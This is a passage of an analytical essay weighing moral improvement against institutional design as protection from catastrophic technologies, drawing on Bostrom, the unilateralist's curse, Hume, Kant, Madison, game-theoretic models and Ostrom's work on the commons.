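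Bostrom does not set out the arithmetic, but it can be reconstructed. If everyone in the residual succeeds, halving it from 8,000 to 4,000 prevents disaster only when the number of destroyers needed lies between those two figures. If fewer are needed, the disaster happens anyway, and if more are needed, it would not have happened even with 8,000. On a logarithmic scale, a halving covers log₁₀ 2, or 0.30, of one power of ten. That is 10 percent of the range if the possible numbers cover three powers of ten, and 5 percent if they cover six. The table assumes six, from one destroyer to a million.

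| People in the residual | Chance of devastation |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 65% |
| 4,000 | 60% |
| 800 | 48% |
| 80 | 32% |
| 8 | 15% |

Shrinking the residual a thousandfold would still leave a 15 percent chance of devastation. These figures depend on the even spread. If experts somehow knew that a technology needed about 6,000 destroyers, halving the residual would prevent the disaster.

A change in the average could also shrink the residual by far more than half. If destructive tendencies follow a bell curve, about one person in a million lies more than 4.75 standard deviations above the average. If everyone improved by half a standard deviation, the typical person would become as decent as someone who now ranks above 69 percent of the population. The residual would fall from 8,000 people to about 600, and the chance of devastation from 65 to 46 percent. This is the best case for general moral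 improvement, but it requires everyone to improve by the same amount. Schools and prosperity may have the least effect on people with delusions or an all-consuming grievance.

Better motives reduce the danger much more when few people have the means to cause harm. Suppose only 10,000 specialists can use a new technique and one person in a million is dangerous. The chance that the group contains a dangerous person is about 1 percent, and halving the share of dangerous people halves that chance. Bostrom expects that some black-ball technologies would need special equipment and training for their first few years. During that time, laboratories could reduce the risk by screening applicants more closely, and governments could prepare other defences.

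American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens already have to assess their staff, a practice that has become more important since the anthrax letters of 2001. Other countries have different rules, so a determined person can look for a country with laxer ones. Screening is an institutional measure that makes a laboratory's workforce more trustworthy by selecting who works there, without making any individual more trustworthy.

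### When a few governments decide

A Type-2a vulnerability arises when a technology gives a few powerful actors, usually states, an incentive to cause mass destruction. Bostrom's main example is "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because missile submarines were hard to find, so neither could expect to gain by attacking first. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. The side that struck first might then have survived fairly unscathed, and each side would have been afraid to wait.

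Attitudes can make a large difference in such a crisis. Suppose a government puts the harm of being attacked at 100 and the harm of striking first at 20, counting the fallout, the economic damage and its concern for the victims. It will prefer to strike whenever it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 20 percent. If its leaders come to care enough about foreign lives to put the harm of striking at 60, they will wait until that chance exceeds 60 percent. A rival who knows this has less reason to fear an attack and is therefore less likely to strike first.

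Bostrom writes that the possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He thinks it would be difficult to change countries' attitudes this much, but less difficult than persuading almost everyone in the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Only the people who control the weapons would have to change, although there are more of them than there are states. Bostrom cites the former military analyst Daniel Ellsberg, who reported that for much of the Cold War the authority to launch American nuclear weapons extended several ranks down the chain of command. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases. Goodwill between two leaders also doesn't guarantee that their successors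 will share it.

### Small gains for many people

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the harms add up to devastation. Bostrom's example is a worse version of global warming, in which the same emissions raise temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. No single driver or factory owner could destroy civilisation, and none would be acting out of malice.

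To show how much altruism would be needed to prevent disaster, Bostrom imagines an action, open to almost everyone, that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their annual income. If half the world's population takes it, civilisation collapses. Few people would take it for no gain. But Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1 percent, which is under $400 for someone earning $40,000 a year, would tempt half the world's population, since most people give very little to global charity.

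Suppose people became twice as altruistic, so that it took a saving of 2 percent of income, rather than 1 percent, to tempt half of them. Most people would now turn down 1.5 percent, which they would have accepted before, but they would still accept 3 percent. The change would therefore prevent disaster only when the saving is between 1 and 2 percent. If possible savings are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 100 percent of income, 10 percent of cases fall in that range.

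Bostrom says donations may be a poor guide to how much people would give up to avoid causing harm, because they might give up more for that than to do good. If so, it would take a larger saving to tempt them, but a large enough one still could. A tax of 3 percent of income on the harmful action would outweigh any saving below 3 percent, however selfish people were.

A modest change in average character might still do more good than the calculation suggests, because somebody has to pass the tax. In a note, Bostrom says that if many people became slightly kinder, society might become more cooperative and support stronger governance. As with the herdsmen and their pasture, voting for a tax that binds everyone takes less altruism than giving up $400 on one's own.

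### Mistakes by people who mean well

Well-meaning people can also cause a disaster by misjudging what they are doing, and the danger increases with the number of people who can act alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help others develop defences or help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

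If each of n people independently has a probability p of mistaking a harmful act for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person independently has a 10 percent chance of acting wrongly, the chance that at least one person does so is 65 percent in a group of ten and 99.5 percent in a group of fifty. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In a fuller version of the model, each person estimates the value of the act with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. When the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a group of four has about a 50 percent chance that at least one member wrongly acts.

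Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards optimism. The jury theorem does not apply here, because the most optimistic member decides rather than the majority. The larger the group, the further the highest estimate tends to lie above the truth. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported one or two dozen rabbits into Australia for hunting in 1859. Many others could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

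Making such people kinder would not help, because they already want what is best for everyone. Better judgement would help. If each of the ten halved their chance of error to 5 percent, the chance of a wrong act would fall from 65 to 40 percent. Without any improvement in judgement, a rule that at least two must agree before anyone acts would reduce the chance to 26 percent, and a rule requiring a majority would reduce it to about one in 7,000. These figures assume that their mistakes are independent. If all ten have read the same flawed study, they will probably vote for the same mistake.

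### Is deferring to the group a rule or a virtue?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They can do this by sharing evidence and reasoning with the others who could act, or by each correcting their own estimate of the benefit. Careful bidders at an auction make a similar correction, offering less than they think the item is worth because the winner has often overestimated its value. In one version of the model, a person should act only if they put the benefit above 0.54 when two people could act, and above 1 when four could.

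People who still disagree can keep their opinions but defer to the group's decision. Institutions can include this kind of deference. In the 1970s, for example, American microbiologists paused recombinant DNA research until they had agreed on guidelines, and a group of scientific journals later began to screen papers for information that others could misuse. Colleagues and editors could notice when someone broke the agreement.

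Someone who cannot consult the others is supposed to imagine a vote among everyone able to act, and to go ahead only if they expect a majority to approve. Nobody else can check an imaginary vote, so this version relies on the person's humility and self-restraint. The advice becomes an institution, rather than a personal virtue, once other people can see whether someone follows it and object if they do not.

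Willingness to defer to others reduces the danger from honest mistakes even if some people lack it. If five of the ten people defer and never act alone, the chance of a wrong act falls from 65 to 41 percent. If nine defer, it falls to 10 percent. With the apocalyptic residual, by contrast, nearly all the danger can remain until the last few people change.

The need for individual restraint also depends on existing institutions. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. He thinks personal caution matters most where society has no such safeguards, as with very rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. The designer of leaded petrol in the 1920s needed to be unusually careful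 because no regulator could catch the mistake. Official guidance for biologists addresses the same gap, according to *Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists published in 2025. Under that guidance, biologists should follow rules when nobody is supervising and act responsibly where no rules exist yet.

Deference also has drawbacks, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone usually does more good than harm. In 1971, for example, Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most of the officials with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful mavericks and forget the others. They also suggest that the imaginary vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported the leak, but the result becomes harder to guess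 as more people are included. The scientists' oath that Joy proposed has a related difficulty, since it would require people to report dangerous work even when their colleagues want them to keep quiet.

The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block an action, because the most pessimistic person then decides. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where each of five permanent members can veto a resolution. A treaty that needs every government's agreement can fail because one government misjudges its value, so being more reluctant to act doesn't always help.

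### The dangers of Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom thinks better motives would offer only very partial protection by themselves, though they could usefully supplement other measures. In his view, only two things could protect civilisation against most vulnerabilities: policing that stops individuals before they act, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. For the policing, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings, and officials examine anything suspicious. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system would take less than 1 percent of world output. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name to remind readers how such a system could be used.

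He also mentions locking people up in advance when unreliable indicators suggest a more than 1 percent chance that they will try to destroy a city. He thinks the public might accept detaining a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after a few cities had been destroyed. Even that ratio would be very hard to reach. A test that recognised 99 percent of the 8,000 dangerous people and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else would miss 80 plotters and flag 80 million innocent people, about ten thousand for each plotter it caught. To bring the ratio down to a hundred, the test could wrongly flag only one innocent person in ten thousand.

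Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views and make everyone more guarded and conventional. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, no independent country would be left to show a better way. Surveillance could also make war between states more dangerous, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments with great power to tax, conscript and persuade their own people.

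Waiting until a black ball appears to build the system might be too late, so Bostrom considers keeping one ready but mostly unused. He accepts that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", a surveillance state that a later government could switch on. As safeguards, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system and letting officials see only the information they need.

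Critics doubt that Bostrom's proposed remedies would be better than the danger they are meant to address. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, treat his proposals as a warning of where uncritical security thinking may lead. Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, argues that a global surveillance state might raise the risk of catastrophe rather than lower it. Bostrom claims only to have found one reason for such measures and leaves their overall merit open. In a discussion of his work, Tabarrok conceded that some of his wording had gone too far on this point, but still thought that even Bostrom's narrower claim was wrong. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a blog post whose author stresses that it is tentative, also opposes worldwide surveillance, partly because it could make totalitarian rule permanent.

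Another criticism comes from Ćirković (2025), who argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group, because oppression can add to it. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which growing surveillance turns more people against civilisation, and governments respond with still more surveillance.

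A novel can't show how often this happens, and Ćirković calls for research to find out. Whether the circle would cancel the benefits of surveillance depends on how well the policing works. If policing stops half of all attacks but doubles the number of people who try, as many attacks succeed as before. If it stops 99 percent, successful attacks fall by 98 percent even with twice as many attackers, but the danger remains if one successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe. Ćirković would rather limit totalitarian movements and deradicalise the people they have embittered, which would target the remaining dangerous people directly instead of raising average character. He presents this, and mapping possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones, as ways to gain time.

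Nielsen is also very reluctant to accept Bostrom's system, but he asks whether people could design surveillance that protected liberty. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet he is surprised by how little harm such companies seem to have done to individuals. He takes some hope from the lack of outside oversight of most existing surveillance, because it leaves obvious improvements to try. However, he has not produced a design, and the behavior of a company that competes for customers is a poor guide to how a government with police powers would behave.

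### How many people could do it?

Very few terrorists have used biological weapons, and those who did caused little damage. This could mean that hardly anyone wants to cause a catastrophe, or that hardly anyone is able to. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* favours the second explanation and argues that many people would be willing to cause one if the means were widely available. The rarity of attacks fits both explanations, so it cannot show which is right. Mass shootings show that some people will use an easy weapon to kill strangers, but most of those killers probably do not want to destroy civilisation.

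Lack of skill has long been a major obstacle to misuse. In 2014, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* called it a "myth" that amateur biology could offer terrorists the knowledge, tools and equipment they needed. *Who Should We Fear More* uses a mathematical model to show why the number of difficult steps matters so much. Suppose, as an illustration, that a state programme has a 90 percent chance of completing each step and an amateur 30 percent, and that a thousand amateurs try for every state. If the project takes ten steps, a success is about 60 times as likely to come from the state programme as from the amateurs. If it takes only two, a success is more than 100 times as likely to come from the amateurs.

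AI systems can make some of the steps easier by supplying knowledge that once took years of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) draws on the work of more than a hundred experts to review the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Several companies released new models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests had not ruled out that the models could give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*).

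Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, thinks that too much of this concern is about pandemics started by individuals. He quotes two biosecurity specialists who warn that the focus on lone attackers leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". If states are the greater danger, the character of a few leaders and officials matters a great deal. But the more individuals can do alone, the less a general improvement in character can achieve. Suppose one person in a million would carry out an attack if able to, and the number of people able to rises from 10,000 to ten million. About ten of them would then be dangerous. Halving the share would leave about five, and the chance of at least one would still be over 99 percent.

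## Whether well-designed rules can replace virtue

A tax can stop selfish people from doing harm, and a rule requiring two people to agree can catch an honest mistake, even if nobody becomes kinder or wiser. In the eighteenth century, David Hume, Immanuel Kant and James Madison asked how far a whole government could work this way. All three thought good rules could get decent conduct out of selfish people, but each set limits on that claim.

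### Knaves, devils and ambitious men

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), Hume took up earlier political writers' maxim that whoever designs a constitution should assume that every man is "a knave" who cares only for his private interest. The constitution should then use that interest to make him serve the public. Otherwise a country depends on the goodwill of its rulers, which Hume counted as no security at all. He did not believe that everyone is a knave, and found it strange that a maxim could be "true in politics" and "false in fact".

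His explanation was that people behave worse in groups. Honour restrains most people in private life, but a member of a party knows that his own side will approve of whatever helps it, and he soon learns to ignore his opponents' complaints. An assembly also decides by majority, so if self-interest sways most of its members, the whole body acts as if none of them cared about the public. A company or ministry full of decent people could behave like a knave for the same reasons.

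Hume's main example was the House of Commons, which controlled the money and could have stripped the king of his powers one by one. He thought it held back because the king could reward members with offices, so most of them would have lost by an attack on the Crown. But the Crown also needed the support of "the honest and disinterested part of the house" for its majority, so the arrangement still relied on some honest members. Hume also doubted that anyone could fix the right amount of royal influence in advance, since the same powers might be too great for an able king and too small for a weak one.

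Kant went further in *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of his 1795 essay on how to end war, writing that people could solve the problem of organising a state "even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent". Each devil needs laws to survive but secretly wants to be an exception to them. A good constitution sets their selfish aims against each other, so that in public they behave as if they had no bad intentions. The designer has to understand how selfish interests can check each other, but does not need to know how to improve anyone morally. Kant also thought that a people can be expected to develop good morals only under a good constitution, rather than a good constitution coming from good morals.

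Kant's claim is about conduct, so a devil who obeys the law is a good citizen without being a good person. It also assumes that the devils want to stay alive, so it doesn't cover someone willing to die in order to kill millions, like some members of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. The threat of punishment gives such a person no reason to obey.

Kant had been more pessimistic eleven years earlier, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784). He wrote that man is an animal who needs a master to stop him from abusing his freedom, but that the master is also human and needs a master too. He concluded that a perfect solution was impossible. Even coming close would require a correct idea of the constitution, long experience and, above all, "a good will ready to accept such a constitution".

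Madison probably wrote *The Federalist 51* (1788), though Alexander Hamilton also claimed it. It was one of a series of newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the US Constitution. Madison wanted each branch of government to have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others, and no control over their pay. Officials in each branch would have both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote. The legislature would be the strongest branch, so he wanted it divided into two chambers elected in different ways. The states and the federal government would check each other, and a large country would contain so many interests and religious sects that an unjust majority would rarely form.

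Madison described this as a way to make up for "the defect of better motives", but he never said that government could do without good motives altogether. In the same essay he called the government's dependence on the people the primary control, and the checks only "auxiliary precautions". A week later, in *Federalist, no. 55*, he wrote that republican government presupposes people's good qualities "in a higher degree than any other form". In June 1788 he called it "a chimerical idea" that any form of government could secure liberty without virtue in the people. He expected voters only to have enough virtue and intelligence to choose decent representatives.

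### How much concern a penalty can replace

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, can be used to compare rules and concern on one scale. Two laboratories each decide whether to carry out slow safety checks. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both do the checks and 1 if both skip them. If only one skips them, it finishes first and gets 5, while the other gets 0. A selfish laboratory does better by skipping the checks whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. But if both skip them, each gets 1 instead of 3.

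Let f be the expected penalty for skipping the checks, and let a be the weight that each laboratory gives to the other's payoff. A wholly selfish laboratory has a = 0, and one that cares about the other as much as about itself has a = 1. Carrying out the checks next to a careful partner is then worth 3 + 3a, and skipping them is worth 5 − f. Next to a partner who skips the checks, being careful is worth 5a, and skipping them is worth 1 + a − f. Restraint is therefore the best choice

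- against a restrained partner when f ≥ 2 − 3a
- against a defector, meaning a partner who skips the checks, when f ≥ 1 − 4a

The first condition is harder to meet unless a laboratory wishes the other harm, because a laboratory gains most by exploiting a careful partner. An expected penalty of 2 is enough to make even a wholly selfish laboratory careful. With no penalty, a laboratory needs to give the other's payoff a weight of two thirds. A laboratory with a weight of one third needs a penalty of only 1, though neither that weight nor that penalty would be enough alone.

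The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If inspectors catch one violation in four, a fine of 8 gives an expected penalty of 2. If moral concern has a weight of one third, the same fine works even when inspectors catch only one violation in eight. Moral concern can therefore halve the inspections a society needs, and good inspectors can make up for a lack of concern.

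Penalties can replace concern for others only up to a point. Deterring a laboratory that wanted to hurt its rival (a weight of −½) would take an expected penalty of 3.5. No fine deters a person who does not care about punishment, so the rule has to remove the option to do harm. The calculation also treats a and f as independent. Kant expected good laws to make people more moral over time, which would let later governments punish less. But if people resented the penalties, their concern could fall.

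### Who provides the rule?

The calculation assumes that somebody imposes the penalty. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom thought many theories of cooperation made this mistake. In *An institutional approach to CPR self-governance*, a chapter of *Governing the Commons* (1990), she wrote that people keep to a rule when breaking it, after the penalty, leaves them worse off than obeying it. A selfish laboratory in the game applies the same condition when it compares 3 with 5 − f. Ostrom called external enforcement "at times a sleight-of-hand solution", because the theorist does not explain why the enforcer would bother to watch people and punish them.

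Ostrom divided the difficulty into three problems: people have to supply a new set of rules, make believable promises to follow them, and monitor each other. She quotes the political scientist Robert Bates, who had shown why the supply problem is serious. Creating an institution to solve a collective action problem is itself a collective action problem, because a new rule benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to create it, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others.

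Suppose that fifty pairs of laboratories play the game above and all of them skip the checks. An inspectorate that made all hundred run the checks would raise each laboratory's payoff from 1 to 3. If the inspectorate cost 50 in total, each laboratory could pay 0.50 and still gain 1.50. But if the benefits grow in proportion to the money collected, a contribution of 0.50 produces only a hundredth of them. A selfish laboratory will not pay, because it would get back only 0.02 while the other ninety-nine shared 1.98.

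A moderately concerned party will contribute to the inspectorate if 0.02 + 1.98a is at least 0.50, which requires the weight it gives to others' interests, a, to be about a quarter. That is much less than the two thirds it would need to behave well without any rule, although its concern must extend to all ninety-nine others and not just to its own partner. If the inspectorate cost 150 instead of 50, it would still be worth having, but the weight needed to pay for it would rise to about three quarters. People who would not behave well without rules may therefore still care enough about others to set them up, provided that the rules are cheap to run.

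One way to get rules enforced is to let somebody profit from organising the others. In one version Ostrom described, an entrepreneur hires people under contracts, monitors their work and keeps whatever is left after paying them. In the other, a ruler does something similar with taxes and force. Both have a reason to punish those who break the rules, because they keep the surplus. But an entrepreneur who treats people badly may lose them to a competitor, while a ruler has only rebellion or military defeat to fear. Kant saw the same problem when he argued that anyone given power over others also needs a master to restrain him.

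In *On the Opposition Between Morality and Politics with Respect to Perpetual Peace*, an appendix to his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*, Kant argued that people must want the rule of law together, and that it is not enough for each of them to want it separately. No individual can bring about this shared will, so he thought that in practice states begin with force and the law comes later. He saw little hope that whoever had united the people by force would then be moral enough to let them make their own laws.

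Scholars disagree about how much virtue this still requires. Paul Guyer argues that the citizens of a just state can be devils, but that those who set it up and run it must be what Kant called "moral politicians", who put duty before advantage. Beade (2017), in *La constitución republicana y el pueblo de demonios*, quotes this view and rejects it. She argues that if a state needed unselfish rulers, nobody could ever found one, and Kant did not believe that. In her reading, he thought that only the perfect republic was out of reach and that a legitimate state could do without virtuous rulers.

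In *Evil, yet righteous*, Bark (2025) reads the passage about the devils more narrowly. Bark argues that creatures who would enslave or kill each other for gain would not agree on a state out of prudence. Kant was asking how to regulate such beings, and his answer was a state with coercive laws. On this reading, the passage explains what laws can do once a state exists, but not how devils could come to have one. This fits Kant's appendix well, and it means that the example of the devils cannot show that founding an institution takes no virtue.

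### Rules that users make for themselves

Ostrom's answer came from studying shared pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin had argued that herders who shared a pasture would inevitably ruin it unless the state took it over or private owners divided it. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) reviewed thirty years of research on that claim and found that many groups had avoided ruin without either remedy. On the grasslands where Mongolia, Russia and China meet, Mongolian herders had kept their traditional system of group property and moved between seasonal pastures. Russia and China had settled herders on state collectives, and China later divided the land among households. About a tenth of the Mongolian section had been seriously damaged, compared with three quarters of the Russian section and more than a third of the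 Chinese.

The comparison does not rule out other differences between the three countries. The evidence from Nepal is more detailed. The government replaced five irrigation systems, which farmers had built from mud, stones and trees, with a modern one called Chiregad. Government engineers studied the farmers' canals but not their rules. Chiregad had much better equipment, but it never delivered water reliably to more than two of the villages, and harvests fell. A statistical comparison of many Nepalese systems, which accounted for size, slope and other water sources, also found that government-owned systems delivered less water to the farmers at the far end.

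Ostrom and colleagues explained such successes by the mixture of people in a group. Some always put themselves first. Others will cooperate if they are sure nobody will exploit them, and some will go first in the hope that others follow. A few may be real altruists. Cooperation can grow if few enough people are purely selfish at the start, and if people can recognise each other and earn a reputation. Such groups can also build up their rules gradually, starting with a small agreement and adding to it as trust increases. Monitoring can take almost no extra effort. When farmers take turns to use a canal, the next farmer in line has a good reason to check that the present one stops on time.

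Ostrom looked for specific rules that successful groups shared but found none, because the rules varied too much from place to place. She did find broader regularities, which she called design principles. The table lists them, slightly simplified, with an obstacle states face when they try to apply each one to a dangerous technology.

| Design principle | Obstacle between states |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries show who may use the resource and where it ends | Knowledge crosses borders, and a new country or company can enter the field |
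| Rules suit local conditions, and those who gain more contribute more | Countries disagree about who gains from the technology |
| Most people affected can take part in changing the rules | Strong states dominate talks, and one refusal can block a treaty |
| Users, or people who answer to them, watch both conduct and the resource | Inspectors need a government's permission to enter |
| Penalties start small and grow if someone breaks the rules again | The first violation may already be a disaster |
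| People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | A government can refuse to accept a court's authority |
| The government respects the users' right to make rules | No higher government exists to support the rules |
| Small organisations work within larger ones | The highest level has little power over its members |

In 2009 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás checked the principles against more than a hundred studies. Two thirds of the studies confirmed that lasting systems follow most of the principles and that failed ones do not. This is good evidence about villages and fisheries, but it does not show whether the principles cause success or whether groups that already trust each other adopt them more easily.

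Rules can also solve one problem and leave another. Catch limits protected north Pacific halibut for decades, but crews still raced each other to catch their share, which put them in danger and lowered the quality of the fish. Boat owners later received tradable shares of the total catch. Ostrom and colleagues concluded that a lasting solution has to both limit access to a resource and change what people gain by using it. Similarly, a law that limits the number of laboratories working on a dangerous virus could still leave those laboratories racing each other.

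### No common enforcer

Villagers usually have a government above them, even if it rarely intervenes. A farmer who refuses to pay a fine has to think about the police and the courts as well as the neighbours. Countries have no such authority above them, so one that breaks a rule faces no penalty unless other countries are willing to impose it. Imposing a penalty hurts those countries too, and each would rather leave it to the others.

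Ostrom and colleagues expected agreements to be harder to reach when a resource is large and complex and its users have different interests. Global problems usually have all these features. Ostrom and colleagues also pointed out an advantage of having many local systems. If ten villages try ten different rules, some will fail, but they are unlikely to ruin every pasture in the region at once. All countries share one atmosphere, and an epidemic can reach any of them, so the world cannot test ten rules against a global catastrophe separately.

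McGinnis and Ostrom were more optimistic in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*. They argued that local and global problems have the same underlying logic, so the principles behind successful cooperation are similar too, and that a global agreement that undermines local cooperation is unlikely to last. In *Design Principles for Global Commons* (2011), the psychologist Paul Stern considered the risks of new technologies as well as natural resources, and concluded that Ostrom's principles apply quite widely but need some changes. He wanted to add self-governing organisations outside government to the usual list of treaties, national regulations and market measures. Scientists can govern themselves by agreeing to stop a line of research, as the biologists who gave up work on mirror life did without a treaty.

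Countries can also punish each other without a common enforcer if the punishment benefits those who impose it or does them little harm. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out gases that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those gases with countries that did not join. Trade sanctions are much less useful against secret military programs, because other governments have to discover them first.

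Kant faced the same gap in 1784, when he wrote that no country could perfect its constitution while it feared its neighbours. He hoped that war and the cost of armaments would eventually drive states into a league with a united power. By 1795 he warned that merging all states under one ruler would produce a "soulless despotism" and then anarchy. He preferred a federation of separate states, and he relied on trade to make governments want peace even without a moral motive. But trade did not prevent Britain and Germany from going to war in 1914, when they were among each other's largest trading partners. States also could not learn to cooperate through devastating wars, as Kant expected, if the first war or accident destroyed civilisation.

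### Capture, abuse and delay

An agency can fail to enforce rules because it has come to serve the industry it is supposed to control, which economists call regulatory capture. The United States Minerals Management Service both collected royalties from offshore oil and inspected the drilling rigs for safety. The Interior Department's inspector general reported that some of the agency's inspectors in Louisiana had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets from oil companies. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing eleven workers, the government split the agency so that the officials who collected royalties no longer supervised safety.

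Hume and Madison would have recognised both the fault, which was the agency's interest in more drilling, and the repair, which gave the safety inspectors a separate interest. But Congress and the public had known about the conflict for years, and the reform came only after a disaster. The motive to repair an institution depends on people with the foresight to notice a fault before it has hurt them.

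A strong enforcer brings a different danger, because a government that can find a hidden laboratory can also find its critics. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson trace a related problem through a thousand years of technology, arguing that those who control an invention decide how to use it, often for their own benefit, and persuade others that this is progress. In the early decades of the British Industrial Revolution, working hours grew longer while real wages hardly rose. Conditions improved later in the nineteenth century, as workers formed trade unions, gained the vote and won laws on factory conditions.

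Acemoglu and Johnson's remedy is close to Madison's, since it relies on groups with opposing interests and enough power to resist. Workers could bargain because factory owners needed them, but later generations and strangers whom an escaped virus might kill have no such leverage. The remedy also relies partly on changing moral attitudes. Its model is the American Progressive movement of around 1900, in which journalists and campaigners changed public opinion of the great monopolies, built organisations and then won new laws.

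Even honest regulators may be too slow. *The struggle to govern the commons* (2003), by Thomas Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, observes that local institutions have protected resources for centuries but often fail when change is rapid. Personal watercraft, small motorboats ridden like motorcycles, are a modest example, because the old customs for sharing lakes had not allowed for them. American sales rose from about 50,000 a year to more than 150,000 within a decade, and Ostrom and colleagues report that the boats caused a disproportionate number of accidents and a series of conflicts with other people on the water.

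New technology can weaken a rule without anyone changing its text. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine of 8 with a one in four chance of paying it was enough to restrain a selfish laboratory. If cheaper equipment lets people work out of sight and the chance falls to one in ten, the expected penalty drops from 2 to 0.8. The fine then restrains only laboratories that give others' payoffs a weight of at least 0.4. Until legislators catch up, concern for others matters more.

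Rules can take years to catch up with technology. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before the public had seen ChatGPT, and the proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added these duties during the negotiations, and they began to apply in August 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this difficulty an "evidence dilemma" because governments that act early may impose useless rules, while those that wait for clear evidence may leave people unprotected.

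Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are less worried about speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that inventions spread only as fast as organisations can change. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise how people worked. If AI spreads at a similar pace, regulators will have time to learn from small failures. The argument is reasonable for harms that grow as more people adopt a technology, such as accidents at work. It is weaker for harms that a single early user could cause, since these don't depend on wide adoption.

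Some rules stay useful longer than others. A law that lists forbidden machines is out of date once somebody builds a new one. Liability for any serious harm, which Joy and Buterin both favoured, also covers machines that nobody has thought of yet. Legislators can also give a law an expiry date, which forces their successors to review it. But the harm may be too large for anyone to pay for, or it may come before the review.

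### Is founding institutions a form of maturity?

If maturity means a whole society's capacity to decide wisely, then a society shows maturity by founding good institutions. Brown and Duguid's call for new institutions would then be a call for maturity, and the dispute over whether maturity or institutional design is the main limit would be only about words.

A disagreement remains if maturity means the moral concern, foresight and self-restraint of individual people. Part of it is about how much moral concern people need. In the example of the hundred laboratories, a weight of a quarter was enough to pay for a cheap inspectorate, but doing without one required a weight of two thirds. If people already have the smaller amount, effort spent on designing cheaper and more reliable rules will achieve more than effort spent on improving character. If they have less, or if the rules are very expensive,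 somebody has to raise their concern first or find a leader who can profit from organising them.

Who needs to be virtuous also matters. A programme of moral improvement has to reach whole populations, but a few hundred ministers, officials and negotiators can draft and sign a treaty. Guyer's moral politicians would be a small group that voters or parties could select. On Beade's reading of Kant, they would need even less virtue. Ostrom's villages are an intermediate case, since they need many people who will cooperate if others do, but very few who are exceptionally virtuous.

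Kant wrote both that a just constitution needs good will and that good morals need a good constitution, which seems circular. His appendix suggests that small steps could resolve this. He argued that even a poor legal order is better than none, and that a despotic government can begin to rule more lawfully before its people are ready to make their own laws. Each improvement in the law can make people a little more law-abiding, and they can then support a better law. But these steps may take generations, and Kant set no deadline for them. A society that can already destroy itself may have to found its institutions with whatever virtue its people have now.

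Rules also need people to maintain them. Voters have to notice when inspectors become too friendly with an industry, legislators have to renew a budget after years without an accident, and employees have to report a superior who ignores the rules. Rewards and legal protection can make each of these easier, but somebody has to maintain those too. Madison thought this chain ended with the people, and that no constitution could replace their virtue.

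## Goodwill and rules in a technology race

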